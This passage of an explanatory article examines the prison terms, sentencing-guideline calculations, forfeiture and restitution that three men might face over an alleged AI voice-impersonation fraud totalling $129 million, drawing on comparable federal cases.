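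A separate proposal, rule 707, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output presented without an expert, such as a deepfake detector's score read out by a technician. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away, so of the three men, only Sheetrit could plausibly be tried under it. Even that looks doubtful, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

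### Two earlier cases about cloned voices

A state case in Maryland shows how investigators can prove who was behind a cloned voice. In January 2024, a recording spread online that seemed to capture the principal of a high school near Baltimore making racist and antisemitic remarks. Police accused the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, of creating it. One forensic analyst found traces of AI-generated content, and Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forgeries, concluded that somebody had spliced recordings together.

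Neither finding implicated Darien. Police connected him to the recording through the email account that first sent it, which was linked to his phone number, and through school network records showing that he had looked for AI tools. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to disrupting the school's operations, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. The Manhattan prosecutors would need similar records, probably from several countries and from people who had more reason to hide their activity.

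Two months later, a New Hampshire jury acquitted the political consultant Steven Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He had admitted arranging thousands of automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, but argued that the state's primary, which the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned, was not a real election.

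## Prison terms, forfeiture and repayment

If a jury convicted one of the three men on every count, the judge could sentence him to between two and 104 years in prison. The judge would normally also order him to give up the proceeds and repay the companies.

### Where the 104 years comes from

Greig's figure of 104 years adds up the statutory maximums, the longest prison terms the law allows for each count. Bot Mutiny lists 20 years for each of the five fraud and laundering counts and two years for each identity theft count.

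A defendant would receive that sentence only if he were convicted on all seven counts, given the longest term on each, and ordered to serve the terms one after another. Federal prison terms imposed on the same day run concurrently unless a statute or the judge requires otherwise. If a judge gave the maximum on all five 20-year counts without ordering consecutive terms, the total for those counts would be 20 years rather than 100.

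Wire fraud that affects a financial institution carries up to 30 years in prison. One of the listed victims is a bank in Rhode Island, but the 20-year maximum in this case suggests that prosecutors did not charge that version of the offence.

### The fixed two years for identity theft

For aggravated identity theft, the judge must impose exactly two years on top of the sentence for the fraud, and may not shorten the fraud sentence to make up for it. McClallen calls this a "max sentence of two years", which sounds as if the judge could impose less. When there are two such counts, the judge may let the two terms overlap fully or partly, so conviction on both adds between two and four years.

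Two years is more likely. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) keep the advice that judges let these terms run at the same time in most fraud cases. In a New Jersey bank fraud case described in *Four sentenced in NJ* (2010), a jury convicted Diego Hernandez of three counts of aggravated identity theft and five other crimes. He received a total of 61 months, less than the 72 months that three identity theft terms would have added up to if served one after another.

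If Spain refused to surrender Soall and Hazan on the identity theft counts, they would not face the fixed term at all.

### Which guidelines apply

The sentencing guidelines assign an offence level between 1 and 43 based on the facts of the crime. A table then converts the level and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range in months. Judges must calculate this range, but since *United States v. Booker* (2005) they may sentence above or below it.

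Loss usually matters most in fraud sentencing, and the Sentencing Commission raised the loss table's thresholds for inflation from 1 November 2026, four days before prosecutors announced this case. A loss of $129 million adds 24 levels under either table because it exceeds both the old threshold of $65 million and the new one of $90 million. The six itemised losses total about $31.9 million, which would have added 22 levels before November and now adds 20. The commission decided against a more drastic proposal to remove half of the table's 16 tiers, according to Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*.

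A judge uses the edition of the Sentencing Guidelines in force on the day of sentencing, unless it is harsher than the one in force at the time of the crime. The Constitution forbids increasing a punishment retroactively. Benesch's *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026) predicts that the new edition will shorten some fraud sentences. In this case, the new edition never treats the loss more harshly than the old one. ArentFox Schiff's *Inflation as Good News* suggested that lawyers with sentencing dates before the new edition takes effect ask for a postponement. The three defendants in this case don't need one, because none of them has reached New York.

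### Two worked calculations

The columns are for a hypothetical defendant who helped to deceive the employees and launder the money, is guilty on all seven counts, and has no earlier convictions that affect his sentence. He is responsible for the full $129 million in the first column and only for the six itemised losses in the second.

| Step | $129 million | Six itemised losses |
|---|---:|---:|
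| Starting level for wire fraud | 7 | 7 |
| Loss | +24 | +20 |
| Ten or more victims | +2 | 0 |
| Substantial part of the scheme run from abroad | +2 | +2 |
| Laundering conviction under section 1956 | +2 | +2 |
| **Level after a trial** | **37** | **31** |
| Recommended range | 210–262 months | 108–135 months |
| Range plus the fixed two years | 19.5–23.8 years | 11–13.3 years |
| **Level after an early guilty plea (−3)** | **34** | **28** |
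| Recommended range | 151–188 months | 78–97 months |
| Range plus the fixed two years | 14.6–17.7 years | 8.5–10.1 years |

Under the commission's new rule for multiple counts, the judge uses the highest offense level rather than adding to it for each of the seven counts. The laundering guideline starts from the level for the fraud and adds two levels. The identity theft counts are not part of this calculation, so the judge adds their two years at the end.

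For a defendant convicted at trial, the bottom of the sentencing range differs by eight and a half years between the columns. Proving the $97 million that prosecutors have not itemised could therefore affect the sentence as much as anything the jury decides. This would be easier at sentencing than at trial, because prosecutors need only show that a loss more likely than not occurred, and the judge can accept a reasonable estimate of its size.

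Without the British company's $11.6 million, the totals are about $117 million and $20.4 million, and both stay in the same bands.

Attempts could matter more, because the judge uses the intended loss if it is larger than the actual loss. Adding the $2.85 million payment that the New York investment firm stopped would bring the total in the second column to about $34.8 million. Two more levels apply above $35 million, so another blocked payment of around $210,000 would be enough to add them. In the first column, prosecutors would need evidence of more than $70 million in further attempts to reach the next band. The thousands of alleged targets may not provide that evidence, because people who ignored the first email may never have learned how much the group wanted.

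The table leaves out several adjustments. Sophisticated laundering would probably add two levels, and a first offender might get two levels off, so those could cancel out. A leader of the group could face up to four more levels and would lose the first-offender reduction. Prosecutors might also argue that the impersonated executives and lawyers count as victims, which could raise the victim count in the second column above ten.

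A real guilty plea would probably do more than lower the offense level by three. Prosecutors often drop counts in exchange for a plea, and a defendant who pleaded guilty only to wire fraud could receive at most 20 years and would avoid the fixed two-year term.

### How much of the loss belongs to a launderer

A launderer's offense level depends on whether he also took part in the fraud. If he committed or aided it, he gets the fraud's offense level. Otherwise, his level is 8 plus the number of levels the loss table assigns to the amount he laundered. This method appears in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2005) and is still the basic one.

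The second method is only slightly more lenient. For $129 million it gives level 32, plus two levels for an ordinary launderer or four for someone in the business of laundering. A professional would reach level 36, one below the man in the first column. The factors for deciding who is a professional include how long he has laundered money, how many sources it came from, and what he has told undercover agents about his laundering. Hazan's alleged boast could support the four-level increase if he made it to an undercover agent.

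His boast of having laundered $400 million could also increase the amount used at sentencing. If a judge believed it and found that all the money belonged to the same course of conduct, the offense level for a professional launderer would be 40, with a range of roughly 24 to 30 years. A careful judge would want records, since people selling a service often exaggerate to customers.

Sheetrit's lawyers would presumably focus on what he agreed to do. A defendant is responsible for other people's transactions only if they were within the scheme he agreed to join, furthered it and were reasonably foreseeable to him. Money the group moved before he joined does not count. In *United States v. Studley* (1995), a case about a telemarketing salesman, the Second Circuit held that judges must make a specific finding about the scope of the defendant's agreement. Knowing about the wider fraud is not enough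 to make a defendant responsible for it. If Sheetrit had agreed to handle only $10 million and was not a professional, his offense level would be 28, with a range of 78 to 97 months.

An acquittal on the fraud counts would also help a defendant at sentencing. Since November 2024, the guidelines have generally excluded conduct of which a federal jury acquitted the defendant.

### Hazan's old conviction

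Edelson reports Hazan's 2008 conviction but not the sentence, which affects whether the conviction counts under the sentencing guidelines. A prison term of more than 13 months counts if the court imposed it, or the defendant was still serving it, within 15 years before the new crime began. A shorter sentence counts only if the court imposed it within ten years before the new crime began.

If the alleged scheme began in July 2024, the 15-year period starts in July 2009. Hazan's conviction would count if he was sentenced to more than 13 months and was still in prison after that date. He would then move up one criminal history category, and his range at level 37 would rise from 210–262 months to 235–293 months. If he was out by then, the conviction would not affect his range, but the judge could still consider it when choosing a sentence, and it would probably come up because it was for bank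 fraud in the same city.

### Does using AI lengthen the sentence?

No federal guideline adds time to a fraud sentence simply because the defendant used AI. Criminal Legal News' *US Sentencing Commission 2026 Amendments to the Federal Sentencing Guidelines* lists no amendment that would do so.

The closest provision is a two-level increase for sophisticated means. Cloning a chief executive's voice for a live call might qualify, although defence lawyers could reply that anyone can buy the software. The dispute would probably not affect the sentence here, because the same provision also adds two levels when a substantial part of a fraud takes place abroad, and a judge can apply the increase only once.

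A judge could still treat the impersonations as a reason for a sentence higher in the range or above it. In 2024 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences where AI made a crime more serious. The defence could answer that the loss figure already includes the damage done with AI.

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for fraud and money laundering committed with AI. Another bill, the QUIET Act, would double certain penalties for automated calls that use AI to impersonate someone. Neither bill is known to have become law, and any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

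Neither bill could raise the maximum penalty for these men, because the alleged scheme ended in February 2026 and a later law cannot increase the punishment for it.

### Sentences in comparable cases

Frauds this large are rare in federal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Proposed Amendments on Economic Crimes Guidelines* counts only 26 people sentenced in fiscal year 2024 in the $65 million to $150 million loss band, out of almost 5,000 across all loss bands.

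A recent email fraud in Florida used a similar method on a smaller scale. The group behind it broke into email accounts, posed as trusted business partners and diverted more than $38 million, according to the Justice Department's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants*. All four defendants pleaded guilty, and their sentences differed by up to 14 years.

| Defendant | Role | Crime admitted | Sentence |
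|---|---|---|---:|
| Kelvin Owusu Nkwantabisa | Led the American side, tracked payments, directed the laundering | Laundering conspiracy | 17 years |
| Leshea Moore | Set up shell companies, managed others | Wire fraud conspiracy | More than 11 years |
| John Jouissance | Set up shell companies, received and laundered money | Laundering conspiracy | 4 years |
| Justice Amoh | Opened accounts under false names, laundered money on instructions | Wire fraud conspiracy | 3 years |

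Nkwantabisa and Jouissance admitted the same crime, so their positions in the group explain the gap between their sentences better than the charge does. The same pattern could mean a longer term for Hazan if prosecutors can show that he ran the laundering, and a shorter one for Sheetrit if he only followed instructions.

The case closest to $129 million ended in a sentence far below the guilty-plea range in the first column, which starts at 14.6 years. Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, posed as a hardware supplier and got Google and Facebook to send him more than $120 million. Lithuania extradited him to Manhattan, where he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and received five years in 2019, although he had no separate identity theft conviction.

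Other New York cases fall between the two. Hassan Nemazee, a political fundraiser who defrauded three banks of $292 million, received 12 years in Manhattan, according to PR Newswire's *Former New York Political Fundraiser Sentenced to 12 Years in Prison*. Tahir Ali Khan led a $24 million bank fraud and received 14 years after admitting crimes including two counts of aggravated identity theft, according to the Justice Department. In the neighbouring federal district, the mortgage banker Aaron Wider received 12 and a half years after a trial over more than $30 million, according to the Justice Department's *Long Island Mortgage Banker Sentenced*. A Manhattan jury convicted a defendant named Mizrahi over a business email fraud. Mizrahi asked for two years and received five, according to Lee's *In Business Email Scam SDNY Trial Mizrahi Guilty Wanted 2 Years*.

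The loss in Nemazee's case was about 12 times the loss in Khan's, yet Nemazee received a shorter sentence. Some judges openly distrust the sentencing guidelines' loss table. In 2006, the Manhattan judge Jed Rakoff sentenced Richard Adelson, a company president convicted of securities fraud, to three and a half years when the guidelines recommended life.

These cases are too few and too different to support a forecast, but they suggest that a central figure who lost at trial would probably get more than ten years, while a minor participant who pleaded guilty early might get three to five. Federal prisoners do not get parole, but good conduct can reduce a sentence by up to 54 days a year. A foreigner could expect to be deported afterwards.

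### What the men could have to forfeit

Forfeiture gives the state the proceeds of a crime or property involved in it. In laundering cases, it covers property that a defendant laundered, used in the laundering or obtained through it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* explains.

A launderer who passed on $20 million and kept a $1 million fee could therefore owe the whole $20 million. If the original money is gone, the judge can usually order him to hand over other property instead, such as a house he bought honestly. The law makes an exception for an intermediary who kept none of the money. But the exception does not cover someone who made three or more transactions totalling at least $100,000 within a year, so it would probably not help anyone who regularly handled this group's money.

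The defence has a better argument on the fraud counts. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), a drug case about a shop employee, the Supreme Court held that a defendant did not have to forfeit money that only his co-conspirator had obtained. Appeals courts disagree about how far that reasoning extends to fraud. If it covers this case, Soall would have to forfeit only his own share of the $129 million.

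Prosecutors can also bring a civil case against the property, without convicting anyone. This could be useful if Spain refused to extradite Soall. If someone deliberately stays out of the United States to avoid prosecution, American courts may bar him from defending his property in such a case. They did this to Kim Dotcom, founder of the file-sharing site Megaupload, while he fought extradition from New Zealand.

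### Freezing money abroad

A company has the best chance of recovering its money in the first few days after paying an impostor. It can ask its bank to recall the transfer, and the FBI can ask foreign authorities to hold the money. The FBI reported freezing about two thirds of the money it tried to stop through its rapid-response process in 2024, but that figure excludes cases that victims reported too late for the FBI to try.

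The process then slows, because an American judge's order does not bind a bank in Lisbon. The Justice Department must ask the Portuguese authorities for help, usually under a treaty, and a local court may have to approve the freeze. Eight foreign countries are allegedly involved, and the money may move between them while officials are still translating the first request.

If a suspect has deposited money in a foreign bank that keeps an account at a bank in the United States, American law lets prosecutors seize an equal sum from that account instead. This can cause diplomatic friction, and the foreign bank then has to recover the money from its customer.

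Cryptocurrency is easier to trace than cash but can be harder to seize. An exchange that holds a customer's coins can freeze them when it receives a court order. Some issuers of dollar-linked coins can also disable particular coins wherever they are held. No company can freeze bitcoin in a private wallet, so police need the wallet's secret key or the owner's cooperation. Nobody has said publicly which currencies the group allegedly used.

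### Sharing and returning the money

A country that freezes stolen money may confiscate it under its own law and keep part of it instead of sending it all to the United States. The United States can likewise share money it confiscates with countries that helped. Under a United Nations convention on organised crime, governments should give priority to returning money for victims, but they decide the arrangements themselves.

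Forfeiture can recover much of what victims lost. In July 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi sentenced Yaroslav Shilkloper, whom Poland had extradited, to four years in prison for a false investment scheme that took more than $3 million. Forfeiture proceedings in the Republic of Georgia had already returned $2.8 million to the victims, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian-Israeli Citizen Sentenced for Multi-Million Dollar Fake Brokerage Scheme* (2026). The judge ordered Shilkloper to pay the victims another $1.43 million.

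Restitution is an order requiring a convicted person to repay the victims. In fraud cases the judge must order it for the full loss, whether or not the defendant can pay. The judge can also make each member of a conspiracy liable for the whole amount until the victims have been repaid in full. Forfeited money does not automatically reduce the debt. The Justice Department can usually choose whether to pass it on to the victims, who must show that insurance has not already covered their loss.

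Restitution does not cover every loss. In *Lagos v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not recover the cost of a private investigation it had started itself, so the hospital systems may have to pay for their own investigations. If a jury convicted Hazan only of laundering, his lawyers could argue that he owes the companies nothing because they had lost their money before he touched it. The British company could also be denied restitution if its loss fell outside the crimes proved in New York.

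Collecting restitution is harder than getting a court to order it. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that offenders owed $110 billion in restitution at the end of fiscal year 2016, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible. The debt generally lasts until 20 years after release from prison, but a deported man with no known assets in the United States has little reason to keep paying.

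Google and Facebook did much better after the Rimasauskas fraud. Google said it had recovered its money, and Facebook said it had recovered most of its loss soon afterwards. The court ordered Rimasauskas to repay about $26.5 million, less than a quarter of what he had taken. Much of the money was still in bank accounts when investigators found it. The group in the AI impersonation case allegedly turned its takings into cryptocurrency and divided them, so a company that took weeks to notice the fraud may find little left to freeze.
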